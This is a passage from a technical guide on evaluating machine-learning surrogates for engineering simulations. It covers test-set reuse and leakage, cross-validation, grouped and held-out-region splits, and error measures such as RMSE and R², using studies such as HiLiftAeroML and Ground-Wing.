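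Using the test error to decide when to stop adding simulations is also a form of tuning. Suppose a team wants an error of 2.0%, but its surrogate's true error stays at 2.1% as simulations are added. After each batch, the team retrains the model and measures the test error, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so each check has a 16% chance of showing 2.0% or less. If the variations were independent, a team that stopped at the first such result would have an 82% chance of stopping within ten checks. Reusing the same test cases makes the checks correlated, which lowers this figure, but randomness in training keeps it well above 16%.

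Developers can also learn from test data without comparing any scores. Someone who sees a plot in which the surrogate misses a low-pressure peak on a test wing, for example, may add training points there. *HiLiftAeroML* (Ashton, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,800 simulations of an airliner with its flaps and slats extended, covering 180 shapes at ten angles of attack. The training, tuning and test cases do not overlap, but the paper discloses that the developers inspected test artefacts while working on the first models and the rules for reporting them. They describe the results as exploratory baselines and ask later users to choose methods with the training and tuning data only, then evaluate on the test set once.

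The disclosure matters more for their close comparisons than for their large errors. On 36 unseen shapes at 22 degrees, the surface-pressure error was 11.65% for GeoTransolver and 11.96% for Transolver, each from a single training run. Looking at test results could easily reverse a ranking that close. When the researchers trained the same networks on flows before stall (the loss of lift at high angles) and tested them on flows after it, the errors were about 40%. Inspecting test data would normally make errors look smaller, so it can't explain errors that large.

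Results on a public benchmark are affected by other teams' choices as well as one's own. If 50 teams each submit one model, all equally good, the leader's measured error will on average be 2.25 standard deviations of the noise below its true error, even if no team ever looked at the test data. Repeated submissions also let each team adjust its model to its previous scores. Several of the HiLiftAeroML divisions share test cases, so someone who tunes a model on one division has also tuned it on some of the others' test cases.

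### A surrogate that kept them apart

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ELMO*, kept their test set out of all tuning decisions. Their surrogate, a collection of Gaussian processes, predicts how fast instabilities grow at the edge of a fusion plasma. They randomly divided simulations of 3,869 plasma states into 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, keeping all 32 outputs for each state in the same part. They computed the scaling of inputs and outputs from the training part alone.

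The researchers used the tuning set mainly to choose the input features and the number of training cases. They started with ten features and dropped one only if the mean R² on the tuning set (the share of the variation in the outputs that a model explains) fell by less than 0.005, which left eight. They also added training cases in batches of 200 and stopped when a batch improved the tuning R² by less than 0.0005. They scored the test set only after that. For the fastest growth rate of each plasma state, the test R² was 0.978 for the simpler of the two physics models they simulated and 0.966 for the other. They later extended the learning curves past the stopping point to see how the surrogate converged, but did not change the surrogate in response.

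Their procedure let test data indirectly influence the choice of features. They repeated the random division five times and chose one set of features from the average tuning score over all five. If the divisions were independent, a test case in one of them had a 48% chance of being a tuning case in at least one of the other four. About half of each test set therefore influenced the choice through tuning, and most of the rest did so through training. The effect is probably tiny, because there were few feature sets to choose from and dropping the two features hardly changed the accuracy. They could have avoided it by setting aside one test set first and redividing only the remaining data.

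A tuning set also wears out with use. *A hierarchy of physics-embedded neural operators for structural dynamic surrogate modeling* (2026), which covers surrogates for vibrating structures, warns that repeated decisions on the same tuning set can bias the selection. One of its studies considered a score that penalises a gap between the training and tuning errors:

J = V + λ · max(0, V − T)

Here V is the tuning error, T the training error and λ the weight of the penalty. For the tower studied, adding the penalty did not materially change which version of the model the researchers kept. The penalty may discourage overfitting, but J still depends on the tuning data, so it does not estimate the error on new cases.

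### Small datasets

A team with 40 simulations can hardly spare 12 for tuning and testing. In k-fold cross-validation, the team instead divides the data into k equal parts, or folds. It trains the model k times, leaving out a different fold each time, and scores each model on the fold left out. Every simulation serves once as a test case, and the cross-validation error is the average error over all the simulations.

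Cross-validation averages the errors of models trained on only part of the data. With 40 simulations and five folds, each model trains on 32. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training cases, those models have errors about 12% larger than one trained on all 40. Cross-validation therefore usually overestimates the error of a final model refitted on all the data, provided the team fixed the model's settings before cross-validating.

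Leave-one-out cross-validation uses as many folds as there are cases. Each model trains on 39 of the 40 simulations, so under the same assumption the overestimate shrinks to about 1%. The drawback is 40 training runs, which may be too many for a large neural network. A Gaussian process needs only one. If its mean is zero and its settings are fixed, the error at case i when that case is left out is

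yᵢ − ŷᵢ = [K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

where y holds the known outputs, ŷᵢ is the prediction without case i, and K is the matrix of covariances between the outputs, including noise. The shortcut has a small leak of its own if the developers fitted the covariance settings to all 40 cases, since case i then helped to choose them.

Cross-validation does not remove selection bias. A team that tries 100 settings and reports the lowest cross-validation error has the same problem as one that tries 100 models on a test set. Nested cross-validation deals with this by repeating the selection inside each fold:

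1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. Run a second cross-validation on the remaining data to choose the settings.
3. Train a model with those settings on all the remaining data and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the scores.

Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings takes 505 training runs. Choosing settings for the final model by cross-validation on all the data, then training it, takes another 101. The outer folds may favour different settings, but the result is still valid because the average score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, rather than any one model. Scaling, principal component analysis and feature selection must also happen inside the loop. However many folds it uses, nested cross-validation cannot account for decisions a person made after looking at all the data.

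The final step is often to refit the model on all the data, which changes what each score means:

| Method | What the score describes |
|---|---|
| Separate test set, no refit | The model that engineers will use |
| Separate test set, then refit on everything | An earlier model trained on fewer cases |
| Cross-validation with settings fixed in advance | Models trained on part of the data |
| Cross-validation, best of many settings | The same, but too optimistic because of selection |
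| Nested cross-validation | The whole procedure, including selection, on part of the data |

A refitted model is usually, but not always, better than the one the team tested. Training a neural network from a different random initialization can produce a different model, and with no tuning cases left to show when to stop training, the team has to set the length of training in advance.

Sharma and Mahapatra (2026), in *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling for Micromixing of Non-Newtonian Fluids*, avoided part of this problem. Of their 218 simulations of small wavy channels that mix two streams of fluid, they used 169 for development (119 for training, 25 for tuning and 25 for an internal test) and generated the other 49 separately. After choosing a Gaussian process, they refitted it on all 169 and scored it on the 49, so the score is for the model they went on to use. Refitting with 42% more training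 cases barely changed R² on the 49, which went from 0.9955 to 0.9961 for mixing and from 0.9948 to 0.9947 for the pressure drop along the channel.

However, the 49 cases had already been used to compare four types of model before the final score was computed. This probably did little harm, because there were only four candidates and the Gaussian process had also come first on the internal test.

The larger concern is how much the measured accuracy depended on the test cases. The Gaussian process predicted pressure drop with a root-mean-square error of 0.54 Pa on the 25 internal test cases, 3.38 Pa in five-fold cross-validation and 10.61 Pa on the 49 separate cases. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, predicted mixing with an R² of 0.996 on the internal test cases and 0.784 on the separate cases. The separate cases included channel shapes between those in the development data.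 Cross-validation can't measure how well a model predicts kinds of case missing from the dataset, and a random split can put closely related cases in both the training and test sets.

### Reusing a test set

Sometimes a team can't avoid using the same held-out data more than once. If it fixes all its candidate models in advance, it can use standard statistical methods to correct for the number of comparisons. Correction is harder when the reuse is adaptive, meaning that each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones.

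Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure, called Thresholdout, that limits what developers learn from the held-out data. Developers can use the training data freely, but they can query the held-out data only through a program. For each model they submit, the program compares the model's average scores on the two datasets. If the scores agree to within a threshold, the program returns the training score, so the developers learn only that the two agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops answering queries once the budget runs out.

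The noise and the limited answers prevent the developers from learning much about individual held-out cases. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy of 63%. In a second experiment, the procedure still found a good model when 20 of the variables did carry information about the label. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the questions reveal overfitting.

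This scheme is awkward for surrogates because many have a much lower error on their training data than on new cases, and a noise-free Gaussian process has zero training error. Nearly every query would therefore use up some of the budget. The proof still holds if any other estimate replaces the training score, so a team could compare the held-out score with a tuning score instead.

The number of cases is a bigger obstacle. For an error measure that runs from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the basic guarantee needs at least 480 held-out cases. For 100 queries with a budget of one, the full theorem needs over a million. Its constants are very conservative, and Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings in their own experiments. Even so, 40 simulations are far too few for the theory to give any assurance. The theory also assumes that the cases are drawn randomly and independently,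 but engineers often place their simulations on a regular grid.

Experience with large benchmarks has been more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They gathered 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original instructions as closely as possible, and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

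Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Random sampling could account for only about one point. The newest models lost the least accuracy and the ranking barely changed, which is evidence against overfitting to the old test images (the adaptivity gap). Overfitting should have affected the newest models most, because they came after the most tuning. On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy on ImageNet almost returned to its original level.

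This is good evidence that years of reuse did little damage to the ranking of those models. It doesn't carry over directly to engineering, because the original ImageNet test set had 50,000 images. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so if the case-to-case variation is the same, a score from 36 simulations is about 37 times noisier. Selection bias grows in proportion to the noise, so a bias too small to notice on ImageNet could exceed the difference between two surrogates.

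An engineering team that draws its designs at random from stated ranges can build a new test set by drawing more designs from the same ranges and running the same solver. The new set will be no harder on average than the old one. Recht and colleagues lacked this advantage because they could not reproduce the original choice of photographs exactly, and the difference was enough to change the accuracy.

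A simpler form of reuse works even with few cases. Someone outside the team holds the test set and answers only "pass" or "fail", and the developers stop at the first pass. Until then they have heard only "fail", so the details of the test cases can't influence their next model. If each attempt has at most a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable model, three attempts have at most a 15% chance of passing one. To keep the total at 5%, the team has to set a stricter pass mark.

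For example, suppose the largest acceptable mean error is 3.0% and the noise with 25 test cases is 0.2 percentage points. The measured error then has to be below 2.67% with one attempt, or below 2.57% with three. These figures assume that the noise is roughly normally distributed, which may not be true if one or two test cases have very large errors.

### A protocol

The following steps combine these precautions for a team with a limited number of simulations.

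1. **Write down the test before training.** Record the quantity of interest, the error measure, the pass mark, the number of test cases and the number of attempts allowed. Choose enough cases for the noise to be small compared with the margin that matters.

2. **Separate the test cases first.** Do this before computing any scaling, principal components or correlations, and before anyone plots the results. Keep related cases together.

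3. **Give the test data to someone else.** The holder should be outside the development team and should run the scoring script. In a very small team, the developers can choose the test cases at the start but run those simulations only after the model is final, because results that don't exist yet can't leak.

4. **Tune on the remaining data.** Use a tuning set if there are enough cases, or nested cross-validation if there are not. Fit every preprocessing step on the training part alone. Keep a log of all the models and settings, including the abandoned ones.

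5. **Decide about refitting.** If the final model will use all the development data, fix its settings and training time and refit it before the test. The test cases should stay out of the refit, so that the score describes the model that engineers will use.

6. **Freeze the model and score it once.** Hand the holder the weights, the preprocessing and the code together. Publish the result whatever it is, along with the number of times anyone has scored a model on these cases.

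7. **If the model fails, choose between a retry and a diagnosis.** For a retry, the holder reveals only the failure, and the developers go back to step 4 with one fewer attempt left. For a diagnosis, the developers look at the failed cases. Those cases then join the training or tuning data, and the team needs new simulations for the next test.

8. **Treat bugs in the test itself separately.** If the scoring script used the wrong units, the holder can correct it and run it again on the same frozen model, and should record both results. The holder should check the script just as carefully after a pass, since teams that look for mistakes only after bad results will correct only the errors that hurt them.

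## Choosing which cases to hold out

An untouched test set can still give a misleadingly low error if its cases resemble the training cases more closely than future cases will. HiLiftAeroML contains 1,800 airliner simulations, covering 180 flap and slat settings at ten angles of attack each. Ashton and colleagues split them into training and test sets in several ways. GeoTransolver's surface-pressure error was 4.5% on a random test set, 4.8% on flap and slat settings missing from the training set, and 48.8% on angles of attack higher than any in the training set. None of the three test sets contained training cases, but an engineer who saw only the 4.5% would have no reason to expect the 48.8%.

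### What each kind of test set measures

Developers have four main ways to choose test cases:

| Method | What the score estimates | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Random split: draw single cases at random | Error on another case from the same mix | The surrogate will fill gaps among cases like those already simulated |
| Grouped split: draw whole groups, such as all runs of one shape | Error on a new member of the same family | Each new job brings a new shape |
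| Held-out region: keep back one part of the input range | Error when use moves into that part | Use may go beyond the training data |
| Space-filling test points: run new cases in the gaps between training cases | Average error over a stated range | Simulations are expensive and the test set has to be small |

The random split in HiLiftAeroML assigns each simulation separately, so the same flap setting can be in the training set at 10 degrees and in the test set at 12 degrees. On average, about six of the other nine angles for a test case's setting are in the training set. The 4.5% therefore describes how well the network fills in missing angles for settings it was trained on. The relevant figure for a new setting is 4.8%.

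The two figures are close because the 126 training settings cover the range of shapes well. The difference can grow with less data. Ashton and colleagues also trained GeoTransolver on 210 cases, chosen either at random or as 21 complete settings. The surface-pressure error was similar (13.1% and 13.5%), but the error in the pressure of the surrounding air was 12.9% for the random cases and 19.2% for the complete settings.

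### Near-duplicate cases

In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) measured how much near-duplicates can inflate a score. They studied a classifier trained on measurements, not a surrogate for a simulation, but the splitting problem is the same. The classifier uses readings from two pressure sensors on a six-metre test loop carrying air and water to predict whether the loop has no leak, one leak or two.

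The loop ran at 15 combinations of air and water speed. Each combination and leak state had a single 30-second recording, with 61 readings per sensor. The researchers cut each recording into 52 windows of ten consecutive readings, each starting one reading after the last, so neighbouring windows share nine readings.

An earlier study on the same loop had reported 100% accuracy. It split the data by time, so every combination of speeds appeared in both the training and test data. Suleiman and colleagues got 93.3% when they repeated this split. They then tested on each of the 15 combinations in turn, training only on the other 14. Accuracy fell to 59.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The classifier raised a false alarm on 34.1% of the windows without a leak and missed 10.2% of those with one.

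The earlier study had also given the classifier the air and water speeds as inputs, so the researchers tested the two choices separately:

| | Speeds given as inputs | Speeds withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination in the training data | 93.3% | 88.4% |
| One combination left out at a time | 62.6% | 59.1% |

Changing the split lowered performance by about 30 percentage points, while withholding the speeds lowered it by 3.5 to 5. The larger drop did not depend on the type of classifier, since none of the nine tested exceeded 61.6% with whole combinations left out. With only one recording for each combination and leak state, a classifier can do well on the time-based split by recognising the recording, without learning how a leak changes the pressure.

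The 59.1% is a rough figure because the researchers had to infer the lost labels of six of the 15 combinations. On the nine labelled combinations alone, accuracy was 50.9%. A classifier trained on more than 14 combinations might also do better. In a second dataset, of sounds from a gas pipeline, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 33.7% when the researchers held out whole recording set-ups, but the dataset had only four set-ups.

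The tuning set needs the same grouping as the test set, because a tuning set full of near-copies of the training data will favour models that memorise. Suleiman and colleagues tuned their classifier on randomly drawn windows, and acknowledge that this repeats the original problem on a small scale. HiLiftAeroML avoids this by setting aside 18 complete flap and slat settings for tuning and 36 for testing.

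Engineering datasets contain near-duplicates, such as one shape at several speeds, successive steps of an optimisation, or neighbouring moments of an unsteady flow. Sharpe and colleagues assign each shape in AeroZoo to a single set with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the shape's digital fingerprint into a number between 0 and 1. Shapes whose numbers fall in one interval go into the training set, and the rest go into the tuning or test set. The assignment depends only on the shape, so a case stays in the same set when the collection grows. A few cases contain a second body, but it is always a scaled copy of the first, so it can't introduce a shape from another set.

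Grouping also changes how much a test set is worth. Suppose each group has m cases and the errors of any two cases in the same group have correlation ρ. For estimating the mean error, n cases are then worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. HiLiftAeroML's 360 test cases from 36 settings would be worth about 65 if ρ were 0.5.

### Holding out a region

HiLiftAeroML's other divisions hold out part of the input range. These are the results for GeoTransolver and Transolver:

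| Test cases | Training cases | Pressure error, GeoTransolver | Pressure error, Transolver | Lift R², GeoTransolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,260 | 4.5% | 5.2% | 0.99 |
| Unseen settings | 1,260 | 4.8% | 5.9% | 0.99 |
| Steepest settings | 1,260 | 4.6% | 5.8% | 0.99 |
| After stall | 942 | about 40% | 39.0% | −0.10 |
| Angles of 14 degrees and above | 788 | 48.8% | 66.4% | −2.87 |

A negative R² means that the network did worse than someone who gave the average lift of the test cases every time.

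All 180 settings in the high-angle test also appear in the training set at lower angles, so the test contains no new shapes. Up to about 12 degrees, the air mostly follows the wing. At higher angles it separates from the surface and the wing stalls, and the training set contains no examples of this.

A shortage of data does not explain the failure either. The low-angle training set had 788 cases, and 126 cases at 22 degrees were enough to reduce the error at that angle to about 12% on settings that were not in the training data.

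To test on the steepest settings, Ashton and colleagues ranked the settings by the average deflection of the four flaps and slats and held out the top fifth. The error hardly changed. The training set can still contain any one flap at its steepest angle, but not together with three other steep deflections.

They defined the stall test from the simulation results. For each setting they fitted a smooth curve of lift against angle and marked the first angle at which lift stopped rising, which was 16 degrees for 100 of the settings and 14 degrees for 44. This gives a clean test, but engineers can't use it as a limit on predictions because they don't know where a new setting will stall. A rule such as "no predictions above 12 degrees" is cruder but can be applied in advance.

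In each of these splits, the tuning cases came from the same range as the training cases. This is right, because tuning choices should not use data from the held-out region. It also means the tuning error does not measure how well the surrogate performs outside that range.

Comparing scores from different test sets can be misleading because one set may be harder. AeroZoo's developers dealt with this by training ISLA once on the random split and again without a particular region, then scoring both versions on the same cases. The ratio of the two errors measures how much leaving the region out of training raises the error.

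- **Shapes.** Leaving out all the blob-like bodies, or all the parts from a library of engineering drawings, did not raise the velocity error.
- **Reynolds number.** Leaving out everything above one million raised the error 1.8 times.
- **Surroundings.** AeroZoo places each body in an enclosure with its own inlets, outlets and walls. Leaving out all enclosures except boxes, or all boxes with a side wind or a second inlet, raised the error 3.8 to 8.4 times.

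For GeoTransolver, the corresponding increases were 0.9 to 1.1 times, 1.3 times, and 2.4 to 5.9 times. On unseen enclosures, both networks were less accurate than a prediction of uniform flow everywhere.

Differences in airflow are a better explanation for this pattern than training set size. When Sharpe and colleagues placed one car in three different enclosures with a single inlet, the air speed near the car differed by only 3 to 7% of the inlet speed. A second inlet changed it by more than 150%. The version of ISLA trained without two-inlet boxes had 2,044 training cases, slightly more than the 2,011 in the random split, so training set size can't explain the pattern.

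Breaking a score down by region can also expose a shortcut without any retraining. Sharpe and colleagues trained a Transolver that received no information about inlets or outlets. Its velocity error was 18% of the inlet speed in open boxes and 120% in spherical enclosures, a difference that a single average would have hidden. In the boxes, the meshing software had placed extra points downstream of the body, so the density of the points revealed the wind direction.

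### New shapes between old ones

Cenzato, Karch and colleagues (2026) built *Ground-Wing*, a set of 770 simulations of racing-car front wings close to the ground. It covers 194 wings, nearly all at four heights above the road. They made three test sets and used them to compare six neural networks.

The main split uses the 174 wings built from 12 standard cross-sections, or profiles, and balances the mix of shapes across the training, tuning and test sets. It puts all simulations of a wing, at every height, in the same set. A random split of the simulations, with 80% for training, would have given a test wing about a 99% chance of also appearing in the training set at another height.

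The drag-outlier split fills half of the tuning and test sets with the wings of highest and lowest drag. The researchers retrained every network for this split. The third test applies the networks trained on the main split to 20 wings with new profiles, most of them made by averaging the coordinates of two other profiles.

The table gives each network's mean error in lift and then in drag:

| Network | Main test set | Drag outliers | New profiles |
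|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT | 0.9%, 0.9% | 2.8%, 1.9% | 1.6%, 4.5% |
| GeoTransolver | 2.3%, 3.2% | 7.9%, 6.4% | 4.7%, 19.0% |
| AeroJEPA | 2.8%, 4.4% | 8.8%, 6.1% | 6.5%, 5.2% |
| GAOT | 5.6%, 7.5% | 13.6%, 8.5% | 5.8%, 9.0% |
| DoMINO | 7.1%, 6.2% | 10.3%, 9.6% | 5.5%, 13.8% |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 8.9%, 13.8% | 20.6%, 14.0% | 12.8%, 38.4% |

Extreme wings mainly made the lift predictions less accurate, and new profiles mainly affected the drag predictions. The choice of test set also changes which network looks best. GeoTransolver came second for drag on the main test set and fifth on new profiles, so the main ranking would have misled a team that expected to work with new profiles.

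These test sets are small. The drag-outlier set has 16 wings, about half of them extreme. AB-UPT's lift errors on it have a mean of 2.8% and a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so a few wings account for much of the average. The dataset exists to study wings near the ground, but none of the three splits holds out a height, so the published scores don't show how well the networks would perform at heights between or beyond the four simulated ones.

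### Why the convex hull is a poor guide

Engineers often expect a surrogate to interpolate well and extrapolate badly. This suggests a simple rule that a test case is fair if it lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with no negative weights. With one input, it is the interval from the lowest training value to the highest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

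Lacasa and colleagues reject this criterion. Checking whether a point lies in the hull takes a lot of computation when there are many cases and inputs. The hull can also contain large regions with no training data, where cases may be hard to predict.

The biggest difficulty is the number of inputs. Suppose an engineer varies eight inputs one at a time, running each at its lowest and highest value with the others in the middle. The hull of those 16 points fills only 1/8!, or 1/40,320, of the box of possible inputs. Random sampling covers more, but most of a random test set would still count as extrapolation. With 100 random training cases, a new case from the same distribution has a 99/101 chance of falling within the training range of a given input. For 26 independent inputs, the number in the Airbus example, the chance of falling within all the ranges is (99/101)²⁶, or 59%, and the hull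 is far smaller than the box those ranges define. Lacasa and colleagues cite research suggesting that neural networks nearly always work outside the hull, which casts doubt on whether being outside it matters.

The published splits support this. HiLiftAeroML's steepest settings all lie outside the hull of the training cases, because their average deflections are higher than that of any training case, and GeoTransolver's error on them was 4.6%. The high-angle cases also lie outside the hull, but the error on those was 48.8%. In Ground-Wing, 11 of the 15 new profiles lie exactly halfway between two training profiles, yet GeoTransolver's drag error on the new profiles was six times its error on the main test set. Whether a new case lies inside the hull matters less than whether the training cases include the kind of physical behaviour it will show, and how densely they cover that behaviour.

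### The voxel and proximity check

Lacasa and colleagues propose checking instead whether each test case is about as close to the training cases as they are to one another. They call the procedure voxel tessellation and proximity. It has seven steps:

1. Sort the training cases into groups, called voxels, one for each combination of the categorical inputs. In the Airbus example these give the position on the fuselage, and there are about 800 voxels.
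2. Put each test case in the voxel that matches its categories. If no training case has the same combination, put it in a separate "residual" voxel.
3. Compare how the two sets are distributed. If more than 5% of the test cases are in the residual voxel, reject the split. Otherwise apply a chi-squared test, which measures whether two sets of counts could come from the same distribution. If its p-value is below 0.05, add data to the voxels that have too few training cases.
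4. For each test case, find the distance d to the nearest training case in its voxel.
5. For each training case in that voxel, find the distance to its nearest training neighbour, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these distances.
6. Call the test case valid if d lies between the two percentiles. If d is larger, the case is isolated. If d is smaller, it is too close to the training data to be a real test.
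7. Accept the split if at least 95% of the test cases are valid.

Suppose the percentiles in one voxel are 0.02 and 0.15. A test case 0.08 from its nearest training case is valid, one at 0.30 is isolated, and one at 0.001 is nearly a copy. More than 95% of the cases in the Airbus example were valid, so the researchers accepted their split.

A perfectly random split will often fall just short of the 95% threshold. By construction, about 5% of the training cases fall outside the two percentiles, so about 95% of randomly chosen test cases should be valid. With 100 test cases, a random split would fail about four times in ten, but it would pass a 90% threshold about 99% of the time.

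The check also misses near-duplicates if the whole dataset is full of them. In HiLiftAeroML's random split, the nearest neighbour of almost every case, in training or test, is the same setting at the next angle. With every input scaled from 0 to 1, these neighbours are 0.11 apart, so the test cases look typical and the split passes. In the grouped split, the nearest training case to a test case is a different setting, typically about 0.5 away, so the check would flag nearly every test case as isolated and reject the split. The method is therefore useful for confirming that a test set is a fair sample of the same mix as the training set, but not for judging whether that mix is the right one to test on.

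### Placing test points in the gaps

When each simulation takes hours, a team may be able to afford only 20 or 30 test cases. Random points can then fall close to training cases or leave large areas untested. *Numerical studies of the metamodel fitting and validation processes* (Iooss, Boussouf and colleagues, 2010) proposed placing test points far from the training points, so that fewer would be needed. In *Model predictivity assessment* (2022), Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues developed this into a method that chooses the points one at a time and corrects for their position:

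1. Describe the intended use as a probability distribution over the inputs, and draw a large number of candidate points from it.
2. Starting from the training cases, choose the next test point by a rule that favours gaps.
3. Run the reference simulation there and record the surrogate's error.
4. Calculate a weight for each test point and form the weighted mean squared error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimate is precise enough.
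6. If the surrogate is not accurate enough, add the test cases to the training set, retrain, and choose new test points.

The researchers compared three selection rules. One picks the candidate farthest from all existing points and from the edges of the range. The other two, support points and kernel herding, also try to match the intended distribution. For support points, the next choice is the candidate x that minimises

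(1/N) Σ ‖x − uₖ‖ − (1/(i + 1)) Σ ‖x − xⱼ‖

where the uₖ are N points representing the intended use and the xⱼ are the i points already chosen. The first term draws the new point towards the places where use is concentrated, and the second pushes it away from existing points.

Points in the gaps tend to have the largest errors, so a plain average would make the surrogate look worse than it is. The weights correct this with a Gaussian process model of the error, which is zero at the training cases if the surrogate reproduces them exactly and grows with distance from them. If C is the covariance of the errors under this model, the weights are

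w = K̄⁻¹p, with K̄(x, x′) = 2C(x, x′)² + C(x, x)·C(x′, x′)

where the matrix K̄ holds these values for every pair of test points, and pᵢ is the average of K̄(xᵢ, u) over the intended use. These weights minimise the expected squared difference between the estimate and the true mean squared error.

In a small invented example, a surrogate with one input has training cases at 0 and 1 and a single test point at 0.5. Let C(x, x′) = min(x, x′) − xx′, so that the expected squared error at x is x(1 − x). This is 0.25 at the test point and 0.167 on average over the range, so the unweighted score is on average 50% too high. The formula gives the test point a weight of 4/9, which lowers the expected score to 0.11. This is too low, because the formula minimizes the score's own expected squared error, which favors a low score when there is only one noisy test point. The bias shrinks as the team adds test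 points, but a weighted score from very few of them can make the surrogate look more accurate than it is.

Fekhari and colleagues tested the method on three formulas, two with two inputs and one with eight. They trained Gaussian processes on 5 to 100 cases, added up to 50 test points, and compared each estimate of R² with the value from a million random points. Even without weights, support points and kernel herding generally approached the true value faster than the rule based on distance alone. Support points tended to overestimate R² slightly, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Kernel herding underestimated it, but the error shrank as the test set grew. The weighted versions of these two rules performed best.

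Leave-one-out cross-validation estimated accuracy poorly on small training sets. For one formula, it estimated R² below 0.3 for surrogates whose true R² was between 0.6 and 0.9. The training points were evenly spread, so removing one left a large gap, and the model had to predict the middle of it. Leave-one-out can therefore overestimate error by far more than the loss of one training case in 40 would suggest.

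All of these tests used formulas that a computer can evaluate instantly. The weights assume that the error changes smoothly with distance from the training data, which would not hold if the error jumped when a wing stalls. In step 5, a team that stops adding points when the score looks good, rather than when it is precise, brings back the selection bias of repeated testing.

### Deciding what to hold out

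In the splits above, the error depends far more on which cases are held out than on how many. HiLiftAeroML's steepest-settings test and its random test each hold out 20% of the cases and give almost the same error. AeroZoo's two-inlet test leaves more cases for training than the random split but gives several times the error. A team should therefore start by listing what will be new when engineers use the surrogate, then hold out cases that are new in the same way. This matters more than the choice between an 80/20 and a 70/30 split.

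A random split is the right choice for a surrogate that will be used only inside its sampled range. The Airbus surrogate predicts how close the panels of one fuselage are to failing under new loads, and its training set covers nearly every position on that fuselage. Holding out a whole section of the aircraft would measure an error that never arises in this use. It would also test a weaker model than the final surrogate, which should be trained on every section. A random split is also right when an engineer simulates each new flap setting at six or seven angles and uses the surrogate for the rest.

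For a test set's average error to hold in use, the mix of cases in use has to match the mix in the test set. Separate versions of GeoTransolver, each trained and tested at a single angle, had surface-pressure errors of 4.9% at 4 degrees, 3.0% at 12 and 11.7% at 22. An equal mix of the three gives an average of 6.5%, but a landing study with 80% of its cases at 22 degrees would average about 10%. The cases in use also have to stay inside the sampled range, so the surrogate usually needs limits on its inputs and a warning when a case falls outside them.

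A team that reports several splits has to keep them from contaminating one another. Of the 290 tuning cases in AeroZoo's random split, 165 are test cases in at least one of three other splits: non-box enclosures, high Reynolds numbers and cars. Sharpe and colleagues allow developers to reuse settings chosen on the random split, but require them to say so.

A split can only hold out variation that the dataset contains. HiLiftAeroML covers one type of aircraft at a wind-tunnel Reynolds number of 1.6 million. An engineer who wants to use the surrogate for another airliner, or for the same one at full scale, has to run new simulations to test it, because none of the 1,800 cases are suitable.

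## Measuring accuracy on the held-out cases

After running its test cases, a team has to summarize the errors in a few numbers. The same surrogate can look excellent by one measure and poor by another, so the team should choose measures that suit the quantity of interest before it sees any results.

### The basic measures

Let yᵢ be the reference simulation's value for test case i, ŷᵢ the surrogate's prediction and n the number of cases. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors:

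MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging them, so large errors count for more:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²]

The maximum error is the largest |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|. In an invented example, five cars have drag coefficients of 0.280, 0.290, 0.300, 0.310 and 0.320. The surrogate's errors on them are +10, −20, +10, +10 and −80 counts, where one count is 0.0001. The MAE is then 26 counts, the RMSE 38 and the maximum 80. For normally distributed errors, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE. Here it is 1.45 times, which suggests that a few bad cases dominate.

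The coefficient of determination, R², compares the surrogate with someone who always answers with the average of the true values, ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

The value for the five cars is 0.93. Fekhari and colleagues call this measure the predictivity coefficient, Q², a common name in the surrogate literature when the cases were not used for training.

Other formulas share the name R². *Robustness investigation of cross-validation based quality measures for model assessment* (Most, Gräning and Wolff, 2025) describes one that divides the variation of the predictions by the variation of the true values. It agrees with the formula above only for linear least-squares models, and it can exceed 1. Some software prints the squared correlation between predictions and true values, which would give a perfect score to a surrogate that doubled every drag value. A report should therefore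 state which formula it uses.

For a whole field, such as the pressure over a car, the usual measure is the relative L2 error:

E = √[Σ wⱼ |ŷⱼ − yⱼ|² / Σ wⱼ |yⱼ|²]

Here j indexes the mesh points, and wⱼ is the weight of point j, such as the surface area around it. A prediction of zero everywhere would have an error of 100%.

### Why R² needs the spread beside it

Dividing both sums in R² by n turns the top one into the squared RMSE and the bottom one into the squared standard deviation of the output, σ. Rearranging gives

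RMSE = σ √(1 − R²)

| R² | RMSE as a share of the output's standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 32% |
| 0.96 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 3% |

A surrogate with an R² of 0.99 still has an RMSE equal to 10% of the standard deviation of the test outputs. If an engineer tests it on cases whose outputs have half that standard deviation and the RMSE stays the same, the error is now 20% of the standard deviation and R² falls to 0.96, although the predictions are no worse.

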